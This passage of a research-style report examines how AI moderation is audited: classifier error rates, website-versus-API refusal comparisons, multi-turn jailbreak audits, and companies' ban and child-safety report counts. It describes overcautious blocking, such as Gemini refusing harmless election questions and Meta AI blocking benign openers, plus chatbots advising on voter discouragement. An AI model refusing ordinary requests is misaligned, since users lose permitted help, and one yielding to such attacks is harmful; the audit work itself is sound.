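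Perspective had the opposite problem on ToxiGen. Its AUC was 82.9%, so its scores separated hateful from harmless texts fairly well, but the threshold was so high that it missed three-quarters of the hateful ones. The table estimates the effect of lowering the threshold. The first row for Perspective comes from the audit. The other rows assume that the scores of hateful and harmless texts follow bell curves that fit the audit's figures.

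| Harmless texts flagged | Hate missed by Perspective | Hate missed by a filter that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 75.4% | 98.8% |
| 5% | about 56% | 95% |
| 10% | about 44% | 90% |
| 20% | about 30% | 80% |

The best row depends on the customer. A support forum for teenagers might accept 20% false positives if a person checks every flag, while a news site that deletes comments automatically might not accept 5%. Hartmann and colleagues found real guidance for customers on thresholds only from Perspective. Google told customers in its documentation not to depend on the scores "for reliability or accuracy".

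On real websites, hate is much rarer than in these datasets, which lowers a filter's precision. With Amazon's error rates on Civil Comments, precision is about 92% when half of the comments are hateful but only about 11% when 1% are. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found this problem when it tested Perspective and several open models on tweets. In every language, full automation would have either removed a lot of harmless content or missed a substantial share of the hate. Among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores, an average of 38% were offensive but did not attack a protected group.

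### Disputed labels

The error rates in the 2025 audit depend on the accuracy of its labels. When the two researchers read the supposed mistakes, they judged 13% of Perspective's false positives and 10% of OpenAI's to be hateful, and 7% to 12% of the missed "hate" to be harmless. They were unsure about another 9% to 18%. Better labels would probably lower the error rates somewhat, but the labeling errors are far too few to explain Google's results or the amount of implicit hate that the services missed.

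Reclaimed slurs are especially hard to label because the same word can be friendly or hostile depending on who says it. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) used 300 posts containing one of three slurs, each labelled by at least five members of the community that the slur targets. The labellers were asked to assume that the post's author also belonged to that community. A moderation API receives only the text, so some of the disagreement between the filters and the labellers may come from missing context rather than poor judgement.

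The study tests some newer filters, including OpenAI's current omni-moderation model, though it isn't a strict replication of the 2025 audit. Posts containing slurs that the labellers considered reclaimed often got high scores for hate or harassment, while many hostile posts containing a slur against women scored close to zero on hate. Both kinds of error from the 2025 audit therefore persist in the newer model, at least for these slurs. The study also reports written explanations from omni-moderation, which is odd for a service that returns scores, so the comparison of scores is more reliable.

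Chance and Chang also added a sentence to the hate-speech policy of ShieldGemma, Google's open-weight classifier, to say that reclaimed language was allowed. The average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for hostile ones. Because the threshold stayed at 0.50, the lower scores had much the same effect as raising it. ShieldGemma recognised more reclaimed posts, but the risk of missing real abuse also rose.

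### The version that OpenAI uses itself

OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024 states that the company applies "a specially trained version of our public Moderation API" to shared ChatGPT conversations and to GPTs, the customised chatbots that users can build and publish. Researchers have often treated the public API itself as the filter inside ChatGPT, and the 2025 audit also describes it that way.

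The audit's results therefore don't establish how OpenAI's internal filter behaves. Special training could have removed the bias against the word "gay" or made it worse. OpenAI may also use different thresholds, and the instructions for a custom chatbot look very different from a comment on a news site. Because the two versions are related, weaknesses in the public one are worth checking for in the internal one, but only someone with access to the internal filter could do that.

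The report gives no error rates for either version. As evidence of accuracy, it cites a 42% improvement by a new public model on an internal test, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and summarises what share of a filter's flags are correct as it catches more of the harmful content. An improvement of about 42% could be a rise from 0.30 to 0.43 or from 0.60 to 0.85, and the resulting filters would perform very differently.

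An outsider could test the internal version indirectly by building GPTs that contain labelled texts and checking which ones OpenAI refuses to publish. Each attempt would give a yes or no instead of a score, and other checks could also cause a refusal. OpenAI might also ban the tester for repeated violations before the test produced enough results.

### Versions that change and services that close

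The 2025 audit is already partly out of date, even for the public services. Microsoft says it deprecated Azure Content Moderator in February 2024, a month before the researchers began, and will retire it on March 15, 2027. OpenAI announced omni-moderation in September 2024, weeks after the researchers finished.

OpenAI tried to reduce the bias that the word-swapping experiment measured. *Omni moderation information for developers* describes artificial training sentences with a blank in them. A sentence became hateful when the blank was filled with a group of people and harmless when it was filled with an object such as "black blanket", so the model had to learn more than the word "black". With 69,000 such examples, an earlier version's score for detecting hate rose from 0.417 to 0.551 on the same precision-recall measure. OpenAI says that this reduced bias "to some degree". Repeating the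 word swaps on the current model would help measure how much the bias has fallen.

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) used Perspective to rescore old texts and showed how much an unannounced update can change the results. In RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used test set, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. Rescoring the same answers from 37 language models also changed the models' order in a public ranking of toxicity.

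Dated version names help with this problem. OpenAI offers omni-moderation under a dated name and as "omni-moderation-latest", which can point to a different model after an update. A researcher who records the dated name at least knows which version a result describes, but OpenAI decides how long to keep that version available. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) repeated a fairness audit of four language models and found that only one was still offered under its original name.

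Frequent retesting would make up for some of this, and it is getting cheaper. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann et al., 2026) describes a method that chooses each query for the information it will add. The method trains two imitations of the filter that both match the scores collected so far. One makes the difference in AUC between two groups as large as possible, and the other makes it as small as possible. It then sends the real filter the texts on which the imitations disagree most. In a test on a filter the researchers had deliberately biased, the method needed 144 queries to estimate the difference to within two percentage points, compared with 5,956 for ordinary sampling. At Microsoft's price of $0.40 per 1,000 calls, that saves just over $2 per estimate, so the method matters mainly for audits that cover many groups and services and repeat the tests every month.

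No testing method works after a service closes. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will remain active until December 31, 2026, and that Jigsaw will not help customers move to another service. Jigsaw stopped accepting access requests after February, so researchers without existing access cannot use these last weeks to check old results.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Some used it to measure abuse on social media, and others to filter training data for language models or to grade the models' answers. To preserve part of this record, the researchers have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. They released only the scores and an identifier for each text, so anyone reusing the scores must find the original datasets, and some of the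 texts may no longer be online.

With this archive, researchers can still recalculate Perspective's error rates on those datasets, try other thresholds and compare a new filter with the old one. But the archive only contains scores from one period, so it can't show how an earlier version would have scored the same texts. Researchers also can't use it to test how changing or hiding a word affects the score, because every altered sentence needs a new score. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* therefore asks Jigsaw to release the models and the instructions it gave the people who labelled its training data.

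## Comparing chatbot websites with developer APIs

Researchers can't get scores from the filters inside ChatGPT or Gemini as they can from a moderation API. They can still estimate what those filters do by comparing two ways of reaching the same model. They send identical prompts to the consumer app and the developer API, count how many answers each one refuses or restricts, and subtract:

gap = share restricted in the app − share restricted through the API

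If the app restricts 40 of 100 prompts and the API restricts 15, the researchers treat the gap of 25 percentage points as the effect of whatever the company adds to the app.

### What has to stay the same

The subtraction only works if the app and the API run the same model. Suppose the API serves a large model that refuses 15% of the prompts, and the app serves a smaller one that refuses 40% by itself. The gap is again 25 points, but the app has no extra filter.

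The *system prompt*, a set of instructions that the model reads before the user's first message, has to match too. Developers write their own when they use the API, but the company writes the one in the app and may keep it secret. Researchers can paste the same text into both, but they can't remove the company's instructions from the app. The difference in results then combines the effects of those instructions and any filters. This comparison can show how the whole app behaves, but not which layer caused a refusal.

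Settings can also affect the comparison. The website and the API may differ in how random the answers are, how long the model reasons, whether it can search the web and whether it remembers earlier chats. Researchers also have to test both at about the same time, because companies update models without notice.

OpenAI has offered API versions of its chat models specifically so that people can evaluate how ChatGPT behaves. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) checked how closely two of these versions matched the app. In 56 conversations of 20 turns each, another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Research assistants graded the answers for behaviour such as flattery, encouraging delusions and referring the user to outside help. The study didn't measure refusals, so it provides little evidence about filters, but it directly tests whether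 the API can stand in for the app.

Testing through the API was a poor substitute for testing the app. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, where it referred users to help 40 times as often. GPT-5 did somewhat worse in the app, though the difference was smaller. Researchers therefore can't estimate how the app behaves by applying a fixed adjustment to API results.

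Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October 2025 results for the GPT-5 API with those from an earlier benchmark, run in August on the same 14 scenarios. In August, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed. Anyone comparing the August API with the October app would therefore have reported a huge difference between the interfaces, even though most of it came from changes over those two months.

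Even a perfectly matched comparison measures only what the app adds, so it misses filters that run on both services. Steel and colleagues, for example, found that Google's Gemini API has a child-safety classifier switched on. A gap of zero also doesn't prove that the app has no extra filter, because a model that already refuses nearly everything may leave little for that filter to block.

### A filter that only the website had

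In spring 2024, the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur and AI Forensics, a nonprofit that investigates algorithms, showed that chatbots would suggest disinformation strategies for the European elections. Google and Microsoft responded by adding filters that stopped their chatbots, Gemini and Copilot, from answering many questions about elections. *Chatbots*, by Romano, Stanusch and colleagues, tested these filters that July.

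Researchers wrote 50 questions about the EU elections and 50 about the US elections, translated them into nine other languages and submitted each version to Copilot twice. Copilot blocked 502 of the 1,000 EU queries and 542 of the 1,000 US queries. For the EU questions, the block rate was 90% in English, 80% in Polish, 74% in Italian and 72% in French, but only 28% in German. In a separate test in five languages, the rate ranged from 62% to 81% when only the name of the European election changed, which suggests that the filter depended heavily on particular words.

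The researchers tested Gemini's website by hand with 100 questions in five languages, and it blocked 98 of them. ChatGPT had no comparable election filter. AI Forensics' *Chatbots* (2024), the summary published with the report, contrasts Gemini's 98% with about 50% for Copilot. The two figures come from different sets of questions, but that doesn't seem to explain the difference, since Copilot's EU rates in the same five languages also average about 50%. In English alone, Copilot's rate was much closer to Gemini's.

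Two features of Copilot's website suggested that a layer separate from the model was blocking answers. Blocked answers always had the same wording, whereas a model that refuses because of its training usually varies it. The web page's code also marked blocked answers differently from ordinary ones.

Romano and colleagues tested ten English prompts about election campaigning, all of which Gemini's website had refused after Google added the filter. They sent the prompts to three Gemini models and eight OpenAI models through the companies' APIs, and none of the 110 answers was a refusal. Some of the models gave advice on discouraging people from voting.

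This comparison met the conditions poorly, because the website test with these prompts took place in April and the API test in July, and the models may have differed. But a different model would not easily explain a drop from ten refusals to none, and the test with 100 questions shows that the website's filter was still working in July. A company that built its own chatbot on Gemini's API would have got a model without Google's election filter.

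Romano and colleagues treat Gemini's 98% refusal rate as a success, but many of the questions were harmless, such as how often European elections take place. A voter who wanted the answer would have seen the block as a false positive, even though Google intended it. Answering also had risks. ChatGPT told the researchers that no EU country makes voting compulsory, when five do.

Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues later developed the work into a general method in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025). They call blocking by a separate layer "active" moderation and changes to the model itself "passive" moderation. They recommend using a new conversation and a private browser window for every prompt, repeating each prompt at least twice, and staying logged out where the service allows it. To find out what triggers a block, the tester changes one word and keeps everything else the same.

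They also repeated part of the Copilot test three months after the original and discovered by chance that the blocking rate for EU questions had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish. In Dutch and Romanian it was also about 30%. Copilot had become more consistent across languages, as the researchers had recommended, but only because it blocked far fewer questions in the languages where it had blocked the most.

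AI Forensics' *Searching for Moderation* (November 2024) reported that ChatGPT's new search feature moderated election questions inconsistently, and that OpenAI did not give researchers access to the data they needed to check its claims about protecting elections.

### One hundred statements and four judges

The most direct comparison of refusals is *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026), from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Germany. The researchers sent 100 sensitive questions and statements to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through both the websites and the APIs. The prompts covered religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and a mixed group that included drugs and violence. One researcher collected all 400 answers from California in one week in October 2025, which controlled for time and location.

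The study's main result comes from GPT-4o, which judged each pair of answers. The abstract reports that the websites moderated 18% of answers for both models, compared with 9% for Gemini's API and 13% for ChatGPT's. But each figure is the share of pairs in which GPT-4o judged that version's answer to be the more restricted of the two. For Gemini, it judged the website's answer more restricted for 18 statements and the API's for 9. For the other 73, it judged the two answers equally restricted or found neither restricted.

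A *sign test* can show how strong this evidence is. It ignores the ties and asks how often a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven:

*p* = 2 × (chance of at least *k* heads in *n* tosses)

Here *n* is the number of statements on which the two answers differed, and *k* is the larger of the two counts. For Gemini, the chance of at least 18 heads in 27 tosses is 6.1%, so *p* is about 12%. Scientists usually want *p* below 5%, which would have required a split of 20 to 7. The table applies the test to all three judges that compared pairs of answers.

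| Judge | Service | Website more restricted | API more restricted | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | Gemini | 6 | 4 | 75% |
| Two researchers | ChatGPT | 3 | 1 | 63% |
| GPT-4o | Gemini | 18 | 9 | 12% |
| GPT-4o | ChatGPT | 18 | 13 | 47% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini | 42 | 6 | below 0.0001% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | ChatGPT | 78 | 5 | below 0.0001% |

All three judges lean the same way, as Lipphardt and colleagues emphasise, but the human and GPT-4o results could easily be chance. Adding GPT-4o's counts for both services gives 36 to 22 and a *p* of about 9%, which overstates the evidence because it uses the same 100 statements twice. The results don't show that the websites and APIs behave identically, either. The human judges saw a difference in only ten of Gemini's pairs, so only a split of at least nine to one would have been convincing.

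Claude's result is far too lopsided to be chance, so the question is whether Claude was measuring moderation. On the ChatGPT pairs, it gave the same verdict as the human judges for only 14 of the 100 statements. *Cohen's kappa* adjusts agreement for what two judges would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Given how often each judge used each verdict, the judges would agree on about 10.5% of the statements by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.14 − 0.105) / (1 − 0.105), or about 0.04, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-4o's kappas were somewhat higher but still low, at 0.18 for Gemini and 0.15 for ChatGPT.

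The AI judges' instructions to count an answer as more moderated if it had more warnings or much less detail may explain some of the disagreement. ChatGPT's website answers averaged 2,752 characters, almost twice the API's 1,389, so they had more room for warnings. Gemini's website answers averaged 1,746 characters, compared with 2,333 for its API, so they may have had less detail. In both cases, a judge could mistake a difference in style for a difference in moderation. The differences in length also suggest that the websites and APIs used different settings, system prompts or models.

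The judging prompts may also have revealed whether each answer came from the API or the website. The published instructions label each answer and require the AI judge to reply with the label of the more moderated one. If those labels were "API" and "WebUI", as the result categories suggest, a model biased towards seeing websites as stricter could have chosen "WebUI" more often.

The fourth judge was a classifier that labelled each answer separately as moderated or unmoderated. Across both services, it flagged 82% of website answers and 58% of API answers as moderated. These combined figures support the headline finding only because of ChatGPT, for which the classifier flagged 86% of website answers and 26% of API answers. For Gemini, it flagged fewer website answers (78%) than API answers (89%). The human judges found a difference of only two percentage points for each service.

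The study also included no harmless statements for comparison, as the researchers acknowledge. So even if the websites are stricter, the study can't show whether the extra restrictions stop harmful requests or interfere with ordinary ones.

### When the app runs a different model

In a June 2026 audit, Steel and colleagues at McGill University tested how well chatbots withstand determined attempts to get harmful content. The audit covered ten kinds of harmful request in six categories, in English and French. An AI model played the user for up to 20 turns, and a judge model from a company outside the audit scored the answers. A run counted as a successful attack if the answer was convincing and specific enough to comply fully with the request.

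The audit has 420 valid runs, 60 for each of seven services. The table shows the share of runs in which the attacker succeeded, so a lower figure means a more restrictive service. The figure for Claude's app is calculated from the separate English and French rates.

| Product | API | App |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| Claude | 2% | about 7% |
| Meta AI | not available | 5% |

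The difference for ChatGPT is 37 successes against 23. If the runs were independent, a difference that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The evidence is somewhat weaker because the runs repeat the same ten requests, but the difference is probably real.

The cause of the difference is unclear because the two services ran different models. The auditors used GPT-5.3-chat through the API, while the free ChatGPT account got the smaller GPT-5.3-mini 93% of the time and the more capable GPT-5.5 the other 7%. The app sometimes switched from GPT-5.5 to the smaller model mid-conversation. The auditors had chosen GPT-5.3-chat because its abilities fell between those of the other two, but it isn't equivalent to a service that mostly ran GPT-5.3-mini.

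A smaller model could score lower without refusing more often, because the scoring gives credit for specific and convincing answers and a weaker model may write worse ones. Extra filters could also have caused the gap, although the auditors saw no block in any ChatGPT run. If OpenAI offered GPT-5.3-mini through the API, testing it there would have helped to separate these explanations. The auditors say they can't tell whether the app's protections or its model made the difference.

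Gemini had the same problem, because its app served Gemini 3.5 Flash 60% of the time and the lighter 3.1 Flash Lite the rest, while the API test used only 3.5 Flash. The similar success rates could mean that the app adds no protection, or that a filter's effect and a weaker model's effect cancelled out. The auditors also reached every API through OpenRouter, a broker that may send requests to a different host from the one the developer runs.

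Meta AI's 5% is even harder to interpret. A filter blocked the conversation in 87% of runs, often at the harmless opening message, and the app sometimes then locked the account for 24 hours. The audit scored only harmful answers, so these false positives made Meta AI look safer. Many runs ended before the attacker could test how the app would handle the harmful request.

The attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only one of 60 API runs, so an app filter could have improved the result very little. It succeeded four times in Claude's app, but a difference of three runs is only weak evidence that the app was less safe.

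Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through the audit, so Steel and colleagues repeated the full API test to measure how much a new version changes the results. The overall success rate rose only slightly, from 58% to 62%, but successes on self-harm requests fell from 10 of 12 to 4 of 12, while those on cyberbullying requests rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6. These samples are small, but they show that two versions with similar overall success rates can behave very differently on particular subjects.

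Repeated runs on the same version often gave different results as well. For 27% of the combinations of service, language and request, some attempts succeeded and others failed. The figure was 50% for Gemini and 35% for ChatGPT. The attacker wrote new messages each time, which caused part of this variation. The variation is still a reason to be careful with studies like *Dual Standards*, which collected one answer per statement from each service. If a model refuses a particular prompt half the time, one attempt on the website and one on the API will give different results half the time, even with no difference between the services.

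### Language, location and the meaning of moderation

The Max Planck group had already run a much larger study that shows why testers need to match languages and locations too. *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, which Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues presented at the security conference NDSS in February 2026, covers over 700,000 replies from 15 models to 1,118 sensitive statements in 13 languages. The researchers reached models hosted on company servers through connections in up to 12 countries, but they used only APIs, so the results don't include whatever the apps add.

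Moderation can be "hard", meaning an outright refusal, or "soft", such as an evasive answer or a long disclaimer. Soft moderation affected 24.9% of replies in Zulu but only 14.3% in German. Counting both kinds, the models moderated 33.8% of replies in Zulu, 27.6% in German and 22.4% in Portuguese. The gap between Zulu and German narrowed because German had the highest rate of outright refusals, 13.3%. Copilot's election filter, by contrast, had mostly let German questions through in 2024, so one layer of moderation may be strict in a language that another covers weakly.

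The effect of location is harder to interpret. Russia had the highest overall moderation rate, 33.0%, compared with an average of 29.8%. But OpenAI's and Google's models weren't available there, so the Russian figure covers only models from DeepSeek, xAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest moderation rate of any model in the study and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had the lowest, so Russia's higher rate may reflect which models were available there.

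Comparing locations for a single model avoids this problem. On statements about German politics, Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated over 50% of replies to requests from India, about 35% from Germany and about 29% from Brazil. The researchers can't say why. A tester who used the app in one country and the API through a server in another could easily mistake such a difference for the effect of an app filter.

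In a better-controlled comparison, Lipphardt and colleagues also ran DeepSeek's open-weight V3 model on their own machines and compared it with DeepSeek's API. They could be fairly sure that both used the same model, although DeepSeek might use different settings. Soft moderation affected 26.8% of replies from the API and 23.2% from the local copy. Outright refusals were about equally rare, at 3.5% and 4%. The abstract and conclusion say that the local copy was more moderated, but the detailed results consistently show the opposite. On statements about religion in China, the API moderated 41.4% of replies and the local copy about 24%, which suggests that DeepSeek adds moderation to its hosted service on at least some subjects.

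All of these soft-moderation rates depend on which classifier is used. Across the 15 models, Gemini classified 15.7% of replies as softly moderated and ChatGPT 16.7%. The researchers' own classifier, which they later used in *Dual Standards*, flagged 53.9%. When people checked more than 12,000 classifications, they agreed with the researchers' classifier 91% of the time.

Much of the disagreement is about definitions. For example, a user writes that gay people are a burden on society, and the model replies that it strongly disagrees and explains why. The classifier labels this soft moderation because the model rejects the user's view, and the researchers agree. Gemini and ChatGPT label it an ordinary answer. Someone who wants to know whether a company is withholding information would probably prefer the second label, since the user got a full reply.

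The classifier's training may also have made it too quick to flag sensitive subjects. The researchers generated many of its examples of moderated text by giving a model 102 unsafe prompts, and many of its unmoderated examples by giving it 102 safe ones, such as remarks about the weather. A classifier could do well on such data partly by recognising the topic. Its 98.7% test score doesn't rule this out, because the test data was of the same kind.

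### Getting the tests to run

Chatbot websites are much harder to test than APIs because companies try to keep automated programs out. Lipphardt and colleagues tried to automate their website tests, but protection against traffic floods blocked their program, so they entered prompts and saved answers by hand. Kirgis and colleagues had research assistants copy messages between the simulated user and ChatGPT, for about 560 turns across 28 conversations. Steel and colleagues did automate their browser tests, using accounts that were already logged in.

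Working by hand limits the sample size and therefore what a study can detect. Suppose the website and the API give different results on about a quarter of prompts, and the website is stricter in two-thirds of those, which is roughly in line with GPT-4o's results for Gemini. A study would need about 270 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a sign test. Running them takes minutes through the API but could take several days of copying and pasting for each chatbot website.

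Many chatbot apps remember a user's earlier conversations, so a refusal in one test could affect the next. Steel and colleagues found no sign of this in their transcripts, but they couldn't always switch the memory off. Using a new account for every conversation would solve the problem, but Google and Meta check phone numbers, devices and behaviour when people sign up. Creating thousands of accounts could also break the platforms' terms of use, and researchers who do so may not have legal protection.

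The cost of API requests is a minor concern by comparison. Steel and colleagues spent about $42 on outside API services for the whole audit, including the judge models, although they ran the model that simulated the user on a university computer. They had to discard about 42% of attempted runs, mainly because the simulated user used the wrong language or revealed that it was running a test.

Some companies' filters also prevent their models from acting as judges. Lipphardt and colleagues wanted to use Gemini 2.5 Flash as a third AI judge, but the API blocked every attempt to have it assess moderation, on safety grounds. In their larger study, they had used the older Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge hundreds of thousands of replies. Auditors who rely on a commercial judge can therefore lose it when the company changes its model or filters. Steel and colleagues avoided that risk by using an open-weight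 model, Qwen3-235B.

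## Anthropic's and OpenAI's counts of bans, appeals and child-safety reports

Outside testers can provoke a refusal by sending a prompt, but they can't study bans that way, because they lose an account with each ban and a ban may depend on weeks of earlier activity. The public therefore has to rely mainly on the companies' own counts.

Social media companies have published similar counts for years. Human rights groups, advocates and academics drew up the Santa Clara Principles in 2018, and a broader coalition later expanded them. Under the principles, a company's reports should include the number of accounts it suspends, by country and by the rule broken. They should also include how many people appealed, how many succeeded, and how many accounts the company restored without an appeal. For automated systems, the reports should give accuracy rates, including differences between languages and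 kinds of content.

Under the Principles, a company should also tell a suspended user which rule they broke, which content broke it and how the company found it. Someone who took no part in the original decision should review any appeal, consider new information and explain the result.

Twelve platforms endorsed the original version, including Facebook, Google and Reddit, but the coalition's *Toolkit for Social Media Companies* says that very few fully met its demands. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the twelve.

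The coalition wrote the Principles for posts on social media, but its definition of an enforcement action includes downranking, where a platform leaves a post up and shows it to fewer people. A chatbot company does something similar when it answers a flagged request with a weaker model. Anthropic's original hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 would not have met the Principles' requirement to notify users.

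### Anthropic's half-yearly series

Anthropic publishes its counts on a website called the Transparency Hub. The percentages in the table are calculated from its rounded figures.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
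| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

In early 2026, bans and appeals both rose to nearly eight times their level in the previous half-year, while successful appeals rose to about 25 times their earlier level. The success rate of appeals therefore tripled, and the counts are far too large for chance to explain the increase.

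One explanation is that Anthropic made more mistakes, perhaps because it introduced new detection methods to ban so many more accounts. Its reviewers may also have become more lenient, or different kinds of users may have appealed. Timing could have a small effect too, since Anthropic does not say whether the overturned bans came from appeals filed in the same half-year.

The reasons for the bans may also have changed. Anthropic's February and August 2025 editions list only violations of the Usage Policy, which sets out what people may not do with Claude. The January and July 2026 editions also list violations of the consumer and commercial terms of service and the policy on supported regions. Anthropic doesn't break down the bans by reason in any of these editions, or say whether the earlier counts already included the reasons added later.

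Anthropic can ban people for their location even if they never ask for anything harmful, such as someone who uses Claude to write poetry in an unsupported country. People wrongly banned for their location may be able to prove where they live, whereas a dispute about suspicious prompts is harder to settle. A wave of location bans could therefore raise the success rate of appeals even if Anthropic judged harmful use as accurately as before.

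The count also leaves out warnings and temporary suspensions, although Anthropic says it uses both, and it doesn't separate free accounts from paying ones. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports an estimate from the filing for Anthropic's initial public offering that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. This suggests that many rule-breakers were paying customers.

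### Why appeals don't measure mistakes

The 10.6% success rate for appeals isn't a reliable estimate of the share of all bans that were wrong. Applying it to every ban would give about 1.2 million wrongful bans in six months, but at most 3.5% of the banned accounts appealed (fewer if some people appealed twice), and they aren't a random sample. Someone who did nothing wrong has more reason to appeal than a spammer with many other accounts, which would make the success rate higher than the error rate. But reviewers may reject valid appeals, which would make it lower.

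Dividing overturned bans by all bans gives a much smaller figure, 0.37%, but that isn't an error rate either. Suppose that reviewers never overturn a correct ban. Then:

overturned bans / all bans = *e* × *a* × *s*

Here *e* is the share of bans that are wrong, *a* is the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, and *s* is the share of their appeals that succeed. Anthropic's figures fit an *e* of 0.37%, or 42,000 accounts, if every wrongly banned user appealed and won. They also fit an *e* of 7.4%, or 840,000 accounts, if only one in ten appealed and half of those won.

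Anthropic could measure the error rate of its bans by having people review a random sample of them, whether or not the users appealed. If reviewers checked 2,000 bans and found that 5% were wrong, the margin of error would be about one percentage point, whether the company had banned 690,000 accounts or 11.4 million. Reviewers would need to see each account's history, and a second person should check a portion of their decisions. Sampling bans separately by reason would show whether the mistakes were concentrated in one category.

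The result would still be Anthropic's own claim unless outsiders drew the sample or checked some of the cases. It also wouldn't show how many dangerous accounts Anthropic had failed to ban. Estimating that would require a sample of still-active accounts. The sample would probably need to include a disproportionate share of accounts that classifiers had flagged, because a random sample would contain very few serious cases.

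The Santa Clara Principles list appeal results and the accuracy of automated systems as separate items for companies to disclose, so a company that publishes only its appeal results has not disclosed how accurate its systems are.

### Child-safety reports by detection method

US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it on their services. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit, receives the reports through its CyberTipline.

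Companies find this material in two main ways. *Hash matching* compares an uploaded file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images and videos. Machine-learning classifiers can flag files that nobody has catalogued. Hash matches should be more reliable because people have already examined the original file. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, its analysts review each image or video at least three times before adding its fingerprint to the list they share with companies.

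For January to June 2026, Anthropic reports the two methods separately:

| How Anthropic describes the reports | Number | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Hash matches | 12,614 | 83.7% |
| Classifier for new material | 2,018 | 13.4% |
| Other, such as grooming or trafficking | 193 | 1.3% |
| Not explained | 254 | 1.7% |
| Total | 15,079 | 100% |

The last 254 are the total minus the three categories. This breakdown is the only part of Anthropic's page that reports enforcement by detection method. It shows that a company can publish such figures without telling offenders how to avoid its filters.

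The breakdown also shows that without the classifier, Anthropic might have missed up to 2,018 of these cases. But the company does not say how many of the classifier's flags its staff dismissed before reporting, or how many of the reported files were misidentified, so the classifier's precision is unknown.

The 2026 figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's earlier ones, because Anthropic now counts reports, each of which can contain several files, instead of pieces of content. The earlier count rose from 421 in late 2024 to 613 in early 2025 and 5,005 in late 2025. The two editions published in 2025 mention only hash matching as a detection method, and classifiers first appear in the edition that gives the 5,005 figure. The eightfold increase between early and late 2025 could therefore reflect better detection as well as more abuse or more users.

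OpenAI publishes only totals for its child-safety reports. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 reports and 126,226 pieces of content for January to June 2026, compared with 75,027 reports and 74,559 pieces of content a year earlier. The number of reports rose by 69%. OpenAI explains that it may report the same user or file more than once, and that the total includes follow-up reports on serious cases. Readers can't work out how many people were involved, or whether hash matching or a classifier found the material. OpenAI filed about eight times as many reports as Anthropic, but that doesn't show whose filters work better.

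Outsiders can at least check the number of reports, because NCMEC receives them and publishes its own annual count for each company. It also names companies whose reports are often of little use. For 2025 it listed 12 companies that each made at least 100 reports and, in more than half of them, gave too little information to show where the offence took place. The list included xAI, Amazon AI Services and Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. NCMEC says reports from xAI and Amazon improved in early 2026.

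A large total of child-safety reports can be misleading. NCMEC received 1.5 million reports in 2025 with some connection to generative AI, and more than 1.1 million of them came from Amazon AI Services. Amazon's reports concerned possible abuse material in AI training data and contained no information that police could use to find an offender or victim. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford also writes that companies mean different things when they tick the "Generative AI" box on the reporting form.

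NCMEC could also help measure false positives. Its analysts label many of the files they receive. If companies marked which reports came from a classifier, NCMEC could calculate what share of each company's classifier reports contained abuse material.

### The layers missing from both companies' counts

Neither company reports on its transparency page how many requests its models refused, how many prompts or answers its classifiers blocked, or how often a fallback model took over. OpenAI also leaves out the number of bans and appeals from its page, although both companies report some appeals under EU law. The missing figures cover most of the moderation pipeline, including the layers ordinary users are most likely to encounter.

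Some of the missing numbers should be easy to produce. Anthropic's API already reports classifier blocks and fallbacks to the affected customer, so the company could total them by subject and product every six months. Model refusals are harder to count, but a company could estimate them from a random sample of conversations, using a published definition of refusal.

### What lawsuits have revealed

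The complaints in two lawsuits against OpenAI contain details about individual users that its public reports lack. These details are the plaintiffs' allegations, not findings by a court.

In *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.*, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 allege that OpenAI's moderation system scored each of his ChatGPT messages and images for self-harm. They say it flagged 377 messages, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. They also allege that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, and that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

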